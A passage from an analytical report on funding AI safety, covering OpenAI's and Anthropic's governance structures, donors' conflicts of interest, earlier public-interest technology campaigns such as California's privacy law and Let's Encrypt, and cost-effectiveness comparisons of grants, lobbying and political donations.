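The foundation controls the company through special voting rights rather than its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release.

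On paper, these powers are stronger than any a minority shareholder could buy. But when the new structure began, every foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

The agreement could also change. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a share listing, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. These public officials can refuse, which gives the agreement a protection that a purely private promise lacks.

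### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes five classes of shares that divide ownership and control of the company. Only one class is for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
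| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with some limits | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

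The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust's special shares let it elect a growing number of directors, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains.

Its majority is weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board on which the trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that person can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control this committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful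 AI?*

Suppose the trustees want to delay a model that management wants to release. They can't order a delay, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. They can ask the directors to act, and they can replace the three directors they fully control. If the founders' three directors disagree, the outcome depends on the seventh director's vote.

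Even if the trust wins that vote, the founders and employees could together overrule it later, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier raised the concern that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. The prospectus makes the arrangement easier to examine, but it also confirms how much depends on the founders.

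There are good reasons to give the founders this much power. They know the technology, and their votes stop Amazon, Google or a hostile buyer from taking over. A trust that nobody could overrule might make a terrible mistake. The employees' role might also avoid a repeat of OpenAI's crisis, since a board that has lost both the founders and the staff would struggle to run the company whatever its legal powers. But the founders' power makes the trust a weak safeguard against them. The seven founders direct their special share by majority, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so no founder can use it alone.

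The trust gains power once enough founders leave. Mowshowitz doubts that it will then focus on AI safety, because its members look better suited to general corporate governance. A similar question applies to the company's safety and risk committee, which had no AI researchers in October. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan does have relevant experience, because he has run a company whose products can kill people if testing fails.

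Nobody has seen this structure handle a serious conflict between safety and money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests asking whether the people with the authority to pause a release would still do so after the company missed a revenue target. Competition makes pausing harder. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. If so, even founders with complete control and good intentions may feel unable to stop.

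### What $1 billion of Anthropic shares would buy

A funder could try to gain influence by buying Anthropic shares on the stock market. At the closing price on 23 November 2026, $1 billion would buy about 11.4 million shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's stake of roughly 240 million shares carries 1.6% of the total vote, not counting the founders' special share.

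11.4 million ÷ 240 million × 1.6% ≈ 0.08%

The buyer would get less than a thousandth of the votes. Those votes wouldn't count in electing the trust's directors, and the founders already have a majority on most other matters. The same rules limit the influence of careless investors, so buying shares to keep them out would achieve little.

Giving shares to charity doesn't necessarily transfer the voting rights. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, because he holds permanent proxies for them.

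### Voice and exit

Owners can put pressure on a company through voice (votes, board seats and argument) or exit (selling the shares or refusing to buy them). In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales model both and find that voice is usually more effective.

Their main point is that a small shareholder pays very little for a vote that does a lot of good. Ignoring any harm to the shareholder personally, someone whose vote decides the matter should support a costly safety measure if:

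weight given to other people × harm prevented > shareholder's fraction of the company × cost to the company

Suppose a measure would cost the company $1 billion and prevent $1.5 billion of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a thousandth of her own, preventing the harm is worth $1.5 million to her, so she votes yes. A shareholder who owns 3.2% would lose $32 million, and would vote yes only if he valued a stranger's dollar at 2% of his own or more. A shareholder who sells instead gives up the vote, and divestment alone usually changes little.

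This result applies best to widely held companies whose shareholders can vote on the decision itself. Anthropic meets neither condition, because the founders hold most of the general votes and shareholders don't vote on model releases. Voters also have to agree roughly on how much harm a measure would prevent. They may agree about a chemical leak, but two shareholders who care equally about preventing harm could have estimates of an AI model's risk that differ by a factor of a thousand.

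### Can shareholders persuade without a majority?

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examined 2,152 engagements between 1999 and 2009 in which a large investor contacted 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance problems. In about 18% of them, the company made the change the investor wanted. Success was more likely when the company worried about its reputation and could afford to change, and when investors worked together on environmental and social issues.

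Frontier AI companies care about their reputations and can pay for more testing, so a group of large shareholders might persuade one to publish its safety results or hire an outside auditor. But share prices rose after successful engagements in the past, which suggests that many of the changes were also good for business, and some companies might have made them without any pressure. An investor who asks a company to give up billions in revenue would probably succeed less often.

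Shareholders can make their requests public by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so management may ignore even one that wins a majority. In December 2023, the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Microsoft report on the risk that its AI would spread false information, and about 21% of the votes supported it. In early 2024, a union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the votes.

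Microsoft published a report on its responsible AI work in 2024. Arjuna's proposal probably didn't cause this, because Microsoft had promised the White House a regular report months before the vote. Both proposals also asked for information, and a company can publish an honest report and still keep training riskier models, although outsiders could use the report to press for a law.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can't get more than about 40%. A 20% result would mean that about half of the votes he doesn't control were in favour, which might embarrass the board but wouldn't force it to act. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of the votes between them.

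For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports. The shareholders had been right to see a serious risk, but other parties imposed the cost of ignoring them.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Safety donors with AI shares may lose money if their grants succeed. Suppose a donor is considering a $5 million grant to a group that wants legal limits on AI training. The grant would raise the chance of such a law by one percentage point, and the law would cut the value of the donor's AI shares by 30%.

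| Value of the donor's AI shares | Expected loss on the shares | Grant plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.3 million | $5.3 million |
| $1 billion | $3 million | $8 million |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $35 million |

The richest donor loses six times as much on the shares as the grant costs. Promising to give the shares away doesn't remove this problem, because the loss then reduces future grants. At the price on 23 November, each Anthropic founder's stake was worth about $21 billion. If the price fell by 10% and the founder kept the pledge to donate 80%, the founder would lose about $420 million and charities about $1.7 billion. Even a founder who cares only about those charities would therefore have a reason to want a high share price.

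The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger version of the same conflict. It can halt a model's release, but a halt might reduce the value of the shares that fund its grants. Its directors are supposed to ignore shareholders' returns when they decide on safety, and would have to ignore the foundation's own budget as well.

The best counterargument follows from Tallinn's reasoning about fast and slow progress. If a law makes AI less dangerous, safety donors need less money, so they shouldn't mind losing some of it. Tallinn's record also supports him, since he backs AI restrictions that could hurt his own investments. In 2023, he said publicly that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing the work Anthropic does.

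The field would also lose a large part of its funding if it excluded such donors. A donor with a known conflict can still pay for good research, and many grants, such as those for better ways to test models, pose no risk to any company's share price.

Even without calculating their own interests, donors who have made billions from a company may sincerely find its safety plan more convincing than an outsider would. Public grant lists can't show whether this bias affects funding, because they leave out the proposals a donor rejected or discouraged. Coefficient Giving may be cautious about advocacy because its main donors own Anthropic shares, but tax law and the fear of making AI a partisan issue could explain its caution equally well.

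Personal ties can matter as much as shares. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. The disclosure let readers discount the funder's judgement, but it didn't make that judgement independent.

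Donors can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the size of their AI holdings next to their grants, or by letting people without such holdings decide on grants that could affect AI companies. SFF's panel only partly does this, because Tallinn still has the final say. Moving shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the prospect of personal profit, but the nonprofit's budget still depends on the share price.

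The most complete remedy is to sell the shares on a fixed schedule once the lock-up ends and put the money into investments that don't depend on AI. The seller would give up the extra money the shares might bring if AI progresses quickly. At Anthropic, an outside shareholder would lose very little influence by selling.

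## Which funding worked in earlier fights over public-interest technology?

Public-interest technology is technology, or rules for technology, meant to serve the public where markets do not. Funders were paying for it long before AI safety became a large cause, so in some cases we can check whether the results lasted. In the four cases below, funders backed a ballot campaign, supported years of advocacy, lent money to a nonprofit, and sponsored a free service.

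| Case | Main funding | Result | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy law | Over $9 million from one man | A state law in 2018, a stronger one in 2020 | Still in force |
| Net neutrality | Foundation grants to advocacy groups, total unknown | Federal rules in 2015 | The regulator repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024; a court struck them down in 2025 |
| Signal | $105 million lent by one man | A free private messenger | Still running, with a deficit in 2024 |
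| Let's Encrypt | About $3 million a year by 2018, mostly from companies | Free security certificates for websites | Over 700 million websites used it in 2025 |

### A ballot measure that never reached the ballot

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, became interested in privacy after a Google engineer told him how much the company knew about people. California lets citizens put a proposed law to a statewide vote if they gather enough signatures. Mactaggart's campaign gathered about 625,000 for a measure that would let people find out what data companies collected about them and who bought it.

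He spent $3.2 million, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, or nearly $3.5 million, according to CapRadio's *How one California voter conquered the trillion dollar tech industry* (2018). Technology companies contributed $1 million to oppose the measure, then decided against a public fight over privacy. IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) reports that, by some accounts, they had been ready to spend $100 million.

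The companies had a particular reason to fear a vote, because the measure would have been much harder to amend than an ordinary statute. According to *The initiative standoff*, a commentary from the business side in Chamber Business News, the legislature could have amended it only if 70% of each house agreed and the change served the measure's purpose. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a privacy law, and both houses passed one with no votes against on 28 June 2018, hours before the deadline.

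This invented example shows why a company might accept a law it dislikes. Suppose the measure would cost the industry $2 billion if it passed, and would still have a 60% chance of passing after a $100 million campaign against it. The legislature's version would cost the industry $1.2 billion.

- Fighting the measure: $100 million + 60% × $2 billion = $1.3 billion
- Accepting the statute: $1.2 billion

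The industry does better by accepting than by fighting, unless its campaign could push the measure's chance of passage below 55%. Mactaggart had paid to get the measure onto the ballot, but not for a campaign to answer $100 million of advertising.

The evidence that Mactaggart's money made a difference is unusually good, because a similar effort had just failed without it. CalMatters notes that lawmakers let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies. But conditions were also favorable in 2018, because Facebook faced a scandal over users' data and the European Union's strict new privacy law had taken effect in May. Without Mactaggart, California might have passed something weaker a year or two later.

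Critics called the compromise law rushed and sloppy, according to American Banker's *Bankroller of California privacy law warns opponents will gut it*, and industry groups soon lobbied to weaken it. Mactaggart responded with a second measure and this time took it to a vote in 2020. It won 56.1%, according to AdExchanger's *Alastair Mactaggart, architect of the CCPA and CPRA*. That lead is larger than the effect Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact on ballot measures, so the measure would probably have passed without much persuasion, and the money mattered most for getting it on the ballot.

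Bloomberg Law's *‘I’m Not in Tech’s Pocket’* (2023) puts Mactaggart's spending on the two measures at more than $9 million and notes that he had since joined the board of the agency that enforces the law. That is a lot of influence for one unelected person. Techdirt's *Rich dude goes back his promise about forcing California into dreadfully bad* (2019) calls the state's ballot measures "playthings for rich people" and argues that Mactaggart didn't understand what his proposals would do to the internet. The objection has some force even for people who like the result, since making a law hard for legislators to weaken also makes its mistakes hard to fix.

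### Ten years of advocacy for net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic alike, without blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. Groups such as Free Press and Public Knowledge campaigned for it with help from foundations, including the Ford Foundation. Comcast, AT&T and Verizon lobbied against strict rules.

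Nobody can say exactly how much each side spent, because federal lobbying reports don't break down a company's spending by issue and many foundation grants supported all of a group's work. The broadband companies certainly had more money, but the advocates also had corporate allies such as Netflix, which did not want to pay extra to reach its customers.

In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadband, proposed rules that could have allowed paid fast lanes. Millions of people commented, mostly in favour of stronger protection, and President Obama publicly asked for the strictest option. The FCC adopted it in February 2015. The advocacy groups probably helped, because the final rules were much closer to their position than the first draft was. But Obama's statement and the internet companies' support could have been enough without them.

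The rules lasted less than three years. After Donald Trump became president, Republicans gained a majority on the commission and repealed them in December 2017, again after millions of comments. A Democratic majority restored them in 2024. Each vote was three to two along party lines, so the advocates' success depended largely on which party had won the last presidential election.

In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to impose the net neutrality rules. The Supreme Court had decided the year before that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress had never passed a clear law on net neutrality, so the advocates had no federal rules after a decade of trying to influence the FCC.

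Net neutrality advocates kept some protections at the state level after the federal repeal. California passed its own law in 2018, which survived the industry's court challenge. It's unclear how much the public lost from the repeal. Broadband companies did not begin blocking websites on a large scale. Opponents of the rules take this as proof that the rules were unnecessary, but state laws and the prospect of new federal rules may have kept the companies cautious.

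### The loan that built Signal

Signal is a free messaging app that shows no advertisements and encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. When it launched its foundation in 2018, Signal said it had never taken venture capital because it thought putting profit first would conflict with serving its users. It also said it had sometimes been short of resources.

Brian Acton, a WhatsApp co-founder who had left Facebook over its use of customer data, solved that problem. The Signal Foundation says he put in $50 million of his own money in February 2018. By the end of that year the foundation owed $105 million, according to ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*, which collects its tax filings. Nearly all of that was an interest-free loan from Acton.

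The loan was more like a grant than it sounds. In 2019 its recorded value fell by $75.3 million, to $29.7 million, while the foundation's restricted funds rose by the same amount, according to Civic Intelligence, a database of nonprofit filings. This suggests that Signal's accountants had reclassified the benefit of paying no interest as a gift, and that Acton had not been repaid. The recorded value has since risen slowly, by about 2.7% in 2024. At that rate it would return to $105 million around 2068.

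If Acton gets his $105 million back after 50 years, and could have earned 7% a year elsewhere, the repayment was worth only about $3.6 million to him in 2018:

$105 million ÷ 1.07⁵⁰ ≈ $3.6 million

His concession was therefore about $101 million, almost the whole loan. The foundation still has a large debt on its books, which he could forgive.

Encrypted messaging would have been common without Acton's loan. WhatsApp finished adding Signal's encryption method to its app in 2016, so most people who benefit from the method got it from a company owned by Facebook. Signal also had millions of users before the loan. Acton's money probably gave people who didn't want to rely on Facebook an independent app with enough staff to keep up with commercial rivals.

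Signal's independence is expensive. Its spending rose from $5.1 million in 2018 to $38.0 million in 2024. In 2024 it received $21.8 million in gifts and $6.4 million in licensing fees, and ran an $8.6 million deficit, according to Civic Intelligence. Its assets would have covered about ten months of spending. Acton is also the foundation's only member, and only he can elect its directors. Users therefore have to trust his intentions, although the app's public code makes it hard for him to weaken the encryption unnoticed.

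### How Let's Encrypt made certificates free

HTTPS encrypts the data that passes between a website and a visitor's browser. To use it, a site needs a certificate from an issuer that browsers trust. The certificate is a digital file showing that the visitor has reached the real site. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate for one site. An administrator could spend over an hour installing it and had to repeat the job every year or so.

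People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the University of Michigan set up the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) in 2013 to issue free website certificates automatically. In late 2014, Mozilla, the EFF, Cisco and Akamai promised the money for equipment and the first staff. ISRG still needed browsers to trust it. It looked into buying an established issuer's trusted status, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but IdenTrust, an existing issuer, agreed to vouch for its certificates. In ISRG's *10 years* (2025), the group's director says that it could not have launched its public service without IdenTrust. A cash grant alone might not have secured that help.

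Automation kept the service cheap. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services, and had 13 full-time staff the following spring. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its income. At the start of 2019, its certificates covered 155 million domain names, at a cost of about two cents per name per year.

Encryption spread quickly after Let's Encrypt launched. According to ISRG's annual report (2025), 39% of page loads were encrypted at launch, and over 95% now are in many parts of the world. ISRG's ten-year review, which uses Firefox data, reports a global rise from below 30% to around 80%. The starting figures differ, but both sources report a very large increase.

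Let's Encrypt was responsible for only part of the growth in HTTPS, and ISRG, which runs it, says it "can't claim all the credit". By early 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than half of the certificates then in use, but they protected only 3.6% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Busy websites mostly used other issuers, and Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) attribute most encrypted page visits to a minority of popular sites. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) reports that browser makers were also promoting HTTPS through outreach, developer tools and changes to their browsers.

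Its contribution was clearest among small sites. Around 200 hosting companies built the free certificates into their services, so many site owners got encryption without doing anything. The certificates may also have helped indirectly with busy sites, because browsers could start warning people about unencrypted pages once every site had a free way to comply.

The service had covered 223 million names by January 2019. Certificates for all of them would have cost about $40 billion at $178 each, but that figure overstates the benefit because hardly any of the owners would have paid that price, and cheaper certificates existed. Free certificates also help criminals. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now use HTTPS.

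The service has lasted, covering 762 million websites in 2025. Its income has become more varied, with sponsorship supplying 40%, grants 24% and other contributions 23%. The method it uses to issue certificates is now a public standard, so other issuers could take over much of the work if ISRG ran out of money.

### Who could undo each result

Mactaggart's $3.5 million bought more lasting change than many larger advocacy budgets have. His threat cost little because state law made it credible. Once he had the signatures, neither the companies nor the legislature could stop the vote. The crypto industry's Fairshake had to spend far more to frighten politicians because it had to show that it could hurt their chances of election. The net neutrality groups had no comparable threat, since they could generate millions of comments but the FCC was free to vote the other way.

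How long a rule lasted depended on who could reverse it. Three commissioners were enough to repeal net neutrality. Amending the 2018 privacy law required a majority in each house and the governor's signature, and lobbyists started pushing for changes at once. The 2020 measure is harder to weaken because voters passed it. Advocates who win a rule should therefore budget for defending it, unless they can win it in a form that is hard to change.

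Officials can't repeal a product that people already use. To undo Let's Encrypt, somebody would have to persuade millions of site owners and hundreds of hosting companies to go back to paying for certificates. But a free product needs continued funding to survive. Signal has to raise about $38 million every year to keep its app running, while taxpayers cover the cost of enforcing California's privacy law.

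### What four cases can't prove

These cases are well known mainly because something remarkable happened in them. Three succeeded, and the fourth succeeded for a while. People rarely write histories of encrypted messengers that ran out of money in their second year, or of ballot campaigns that their opponents could ignore.

Looking only at successful campaigns makes success seem cheaper than it is. Suppose 40 wealthy people each spent $3.5 million on a ballot campaign and only one got a law. Together they would have spent $140 million for one law, but a funder who had heard only of the winner would expect to pay $3.5 million. A fair estimate would need a list of campaigns drawn up before anyone knew the results, like the sample of lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed.

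Even in the successful cases, factors other than funding may also explain the result. A data scandal, a president and the browser makers each pushed toward the outcomes the funders wanted. Comparing four cases can't separate these influences from the effect of the money, because the cases differ in too many ways. The people who know these cases best also tend to have a stake in them, as the creators of Let's Encrypt did when they measured its effect.

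A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. California's law shows that the richer side doesn't always win, and net neutrality shows that winning a rule doesn't settle the matter. Case histories can also show how a strategy worked, such as how the 70% amendment threshold gave Mactaggart his bargaining power, but not how often it will work again.

### What carries over to AI safety

California and about half of the other states still allow ballot measures, and American tax law treats work on them as lobbying, which public charities may do within limits. An AI safety measure with popular support could push a legislature to act, as Mactaggart's did. But AI companies and their investors could afford to spend much more on opposing it. The $100 million that alarmed observers in 2018 is less than Leading the Future said it raised in 2025. AI companies can also write their own ballot measures.

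Federal law could still preempt even a measure that state legislators can hardly amend. The net neutrality case suggests that if a federal agency regulated AI under an old or unclear statute, the next administration could repeal the rules or a court could strike them down. A specific act of Congress would be much safer.

Public opinion is partly comparable. Voters in 2018 could easily imagine a company selling their personal data. Many voters in 2026 were worried about AI, but jobs, children and data centres are closer to daily life than possibly losing control of a future system. A campaign built on visible harms may therefore produce a popular law that does little about the most serious harms. Safety groups have already faced this problem in their alliance against preemption.

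The product cases are most relevant to tools that are easy to copy and useful to the people who install them. A free, automated test for AI agents could spread as Let's Encrypt's certificates did, especially if cloud providers included it by default and insurers or large customers asked for it. Let's Encrypt needed help from browser makers and an established certificate issuer, and a safety tool would need similar allies among the companies that run AI systems. Those companies will be less willing to help if the tool slows their models down or delays a release. The tool may also need constant revision, because a test that works on one model can fail on the next.

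Signal's example is harder to follow. Acton could fund an alternative to WhatsApp and the other big messaging apps because a good messenger costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than 2,000 times what Signal spent in 2024, and no donor in the field could fund a nonprofit rival to the frontier AI companies. Such a rival also would not make the other companies' models safer, whereas a person who switches to Signal gets more privacy whatever Facebook does.

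## When should a funder choose grants, politics or investment?

The best route depends on who the funder is and on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Comparing the three routes on one scale can show which of those numbers determine the best choice, though it can't supply the numbers themselves.

### One scale for every route

To compare routes, it helps to split the change in the leverage formula into parts:

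leverage = (chance of changing the outcome × size of the change × additionality − expected harm) ÷ net cost

The size of the change needs a common unit, which here is the most that all AI safety funders together should be willing to pay for the outcome. Expected harm includes backlash, badly written laws and products that speed up dangerous AI development.

The table applies the formula to an American in the top tax bracket who has $1 million in cash. The net costs come from the earlier tax and concession examples. The estimate of the super PAC's effect on the election comes from a model in Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). The other inputs are assumptions.

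| Use of $1 million | Chance of changing the outcome | Size of the change | Additionality | Expected harm | Net cost | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a research charity | 10% | $20 million | 60% | $0.1 million | $0.66 million | 1.7 |
| Stake in a safety start-up | 20% | $10 million | 25% | $0.1 million | $0.27 million | 1.5 |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying | 0.2% | $1 billion | 80% | $0.3 million | $1 million | 1.3 |
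| Gift to a super PAC in a close primary | 2.4% | $40 million | 80% | $0.2 million | $1 million | 0.6 |

The grant comes first, but small changes reverse the order:

- If the grant's additionality is 45% instead of 60%, its leverage falls to 1.2, below both the stake and the lobbying.
- If the lobbying raises the chance of a good law by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.2, it draws level with the grant.
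- If the investor values money that comes back in seven years at only half its market value, the stake's leverage falls to 0.6.
- If the rival candidate would vote the same way on AI, the seat is worth perhaps $4 million, and the super PAC gift does more harm than good.
- If 143 people give $7,000 each directly to the candidate instead, Neyman's model implies a gain of about 9.5 percentage points. Leverage rises to 2.8, the highest of all, assuming the last dollar works as well as the first.

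No study could measure lobbying precisely enough to distinguish an effect of 0.2 points from one of 0.25, so a funder shouldn't choose one route over another because it scores 1.7 rather than 1.3. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to check. Someone considering the grant should ask other funders whether they would pay for the work, and someone considering the campaign should find out what the rival thinks about AI.

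### Does advocacy money beat research money?

The main argument for advocacy is that it gets so little funding. Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) suggests that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested". Dickens was comparing AI safety with work on how AI will affect animals, but the same rule would strongly favour advocacy. If advocacy gets 2.5% of AI safety funding and matters as much as everything else combined, another dollar for advocacy does 39 times as much good as another dollar for the rest (97.5 ÷ 2.5). If everything else matters ten times as much, the dollar for advocacy still does 3.9 times as much good.

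That result depends on advocacy's share of the money, which is very uncertain. If the share is 10%, the factor of 3.9 falls to 0.9 and the advantage disappears. The rule also assumes that both fields have good projects in need of money, but advocacy may get little partly because few people do it well. Companies can also respond to safety groups' lobbying by lobbying harder themselves, whereas research grants don't prompt anyone to fund research that makes AI less safe.

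Large funders can pay for research but are cautious about lobbying, so a small donor who is free to support either will often add more by supporting lobbying. Neyman similarly says that billionaires already fund the best technical research.

The donor still has to pick a group that needs the money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with a question that quotes a list of seven groups. The list describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as less short of money because of its large grants from Open Philanthropy, while others were looking for funds. Donors can also support advocacy and keep their tax deduction, because some charities, such as MIRI, try to persuade the public too.

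### The five-times estimate

Zach Stein-Perlman, who used to run AI Lab Watch and now studies where philanthropists should give, gave the best-known estimate of the impact of political giving in a reply in the same discussion. He wrote on 1 October 2025 that some gifts to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". He warned that such gifts are public and more complicated, and invited US permanent residents with at least $20,000 to give to contact him.

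He published the estimate without a calculation, a range or a list of recipients. Some secrecy is reasonable, because opponents could use a list of promising candidates to choose their targets. Neyman's *My working group on the best donation opportunities* says that he, Stein-Perlman and others were writing a guide with a cost-effectiveness analysis of each option, and offers advice to people who give at least $30,000 a year. Those donors may have seen good evidence for the factor of five, but other readers have no way to check it.

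The fullest public calculation is Neyman's case for Alex Bores, which he posted when Bores entered the race less than three weeks later. Neyman estimated the price of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point:

- Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes: 1.6%
- Cost of 1,000 more votes at $300 each: $300,000
- Cost of one percentage point: $300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000
- Cost if early money is worth twice as much, because it attracts endorsements: about $95,000
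- Cost after a 10% allowance for extra spending by opponents: about $105,000

For gifts on the day of the announcement, he put the cost at $85,000.

Neyman then estimated how much Bores winning the seat would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower this risk by five percentage points. He attributed a tenth of that reduction to Congress, supposed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office.

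5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

A reader of the post calculated that this costs $4 million to $5 million to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The reader had seen $100 million used as the threshold for a good bet.

### How well does the model hold up?

Dickens rebuilt the first half of the model in *Epistemic spot check* and found it reasonable but less certain than Neyman had suggested. He gave even odds that the cost of a percentage point lay between $36,000 and $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the price of a vote, which Neyman had put at $300, based largely on intuition and on numbers that experts mention casually. Dickens also thought the 10% allowance for opponents was too low.

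The race gives some reason to doubt Neyman's estimate of $300 per vote. At that price, the $19 million that Bores's supporters spent would have bought about 63,000 votes in a primary where Neyman expected 90,000 people to vote, yet Bores lost. Neyman was estimating the effect of an additional dollar in a race with much less spending, and he considered super PAC money about a quarter as effective as early direct gifts, so the result doesn't refute him. But it suggests that returns fall quickly once a race becomes famous.

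The doubling for early money is also hard to verify. As *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* points out, donors may give early to candidates who were going to win anyway, which would make early money look more powerful than it is. By mid-April 2022, Flynn had raised 60% more in itemised donations than Andrea Salinas, but Salinas, who raised 80% of hers within Oregon, won.

Dickens left out the most doubtful step, from winning a seat to preventing a disaster. Lasher, the winner, promised the same AI regulation as Bores. If he achieves three-quarters of what Bores would have achieved, electing Bores would have been worth only a quarter of Neyman's estimate. If each percentage point also costs $380,000, cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point costs $76 million. If the assumed benefit of wise government is halved as well, the cost rises to $152 million, which is above the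 reader's threshold. None of these changes is extreme, but it takes all three to exceed the threshold.

Neyman's comparisons with other giving are less detailed than his election model. In December 2025, he claimed that gifts to Bores that month were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or 10 times as good for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. The first figure is higher because he thinks Bores would also help the future go well if no takeover happens. In his original post, he guessed that the money needed to elect Bores could instead create about ten careers in AI governance. He thought electing Bores was worth more than that, but perhaps less than ten times as much.

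Leicht disagrees with putting more money into hard-fought races. He thinks most of the benefit of political money comes from helping politicians find a way to talk about AI safety that suits their voters. Once a group has enough money to do that, he expects further spending to achieve much less.

Even if Stein-Perlman's factor of five was right for direct gifts, it wouldn't apply to super PACs. If super PAC money is a quarter as effective as direct gifts, it is only 1.25 times as good as money for the best 501(c)(4)s. A donor with highly appreciated stock also pays more after tax to support a super PAC, which lowers the ratio to about 0.95. The estimate is therefore most useful to people giving a few thousand dollars to each of several candidates, and much less useful to a donor with $10 million.

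### Conditions for each choice

A grant makes the most sense for work that has no buyer and whose results must be public, such as independent tests of AI models. The funder also needs a reason to think nobody else would pay for it. For example, Coefficient Giving may have rejected the project for reasons the funder disagrees with.

Political spending is better when a decision is coming soon, could go either way and would be hard to reverse. A vote next month that depends on two undecided senators meets the first two conditions. Statutes are usually harder to reverse than agency rules, as the net neutrality campaigners learned. For an election, the candidates must also differ on AI. Lobbying groups take years to build, so it is better to give a competent one a modest budget early and more when such a decision approaches.

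An investment is the right tool when a product can earn revenue but ordinary investors hold back. The funder should be able to give a good reason for their reluctance, such as that the law that will create the customers hasn't passed yet, rather than that the founders are hard to work with. Shares in the largest AI companies don't meet this condition, because ordinary investors already buy them. Stein-Perlman thinks such bets have a negligible effect on the speed of AI progress. If so, they do little harm, but their only real benefit is the profit a donor can give away later.

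### Four kinds of funder

**A private foundation** can't lobby or campaign, so it mainly chooses between grants and investments. Its money has already earned a tax deduction, so a $1 million grant costs it the full $1 million. In the table, that lowers the grant's leverage from 1.7 to 1.1 and puts the start-up ahead. The foundation should take that result seriously only if it doesn't need the money back soon and has found a company that other investors won't fund. Otherwise it should make grants, including general support for charities that do some lobbying.

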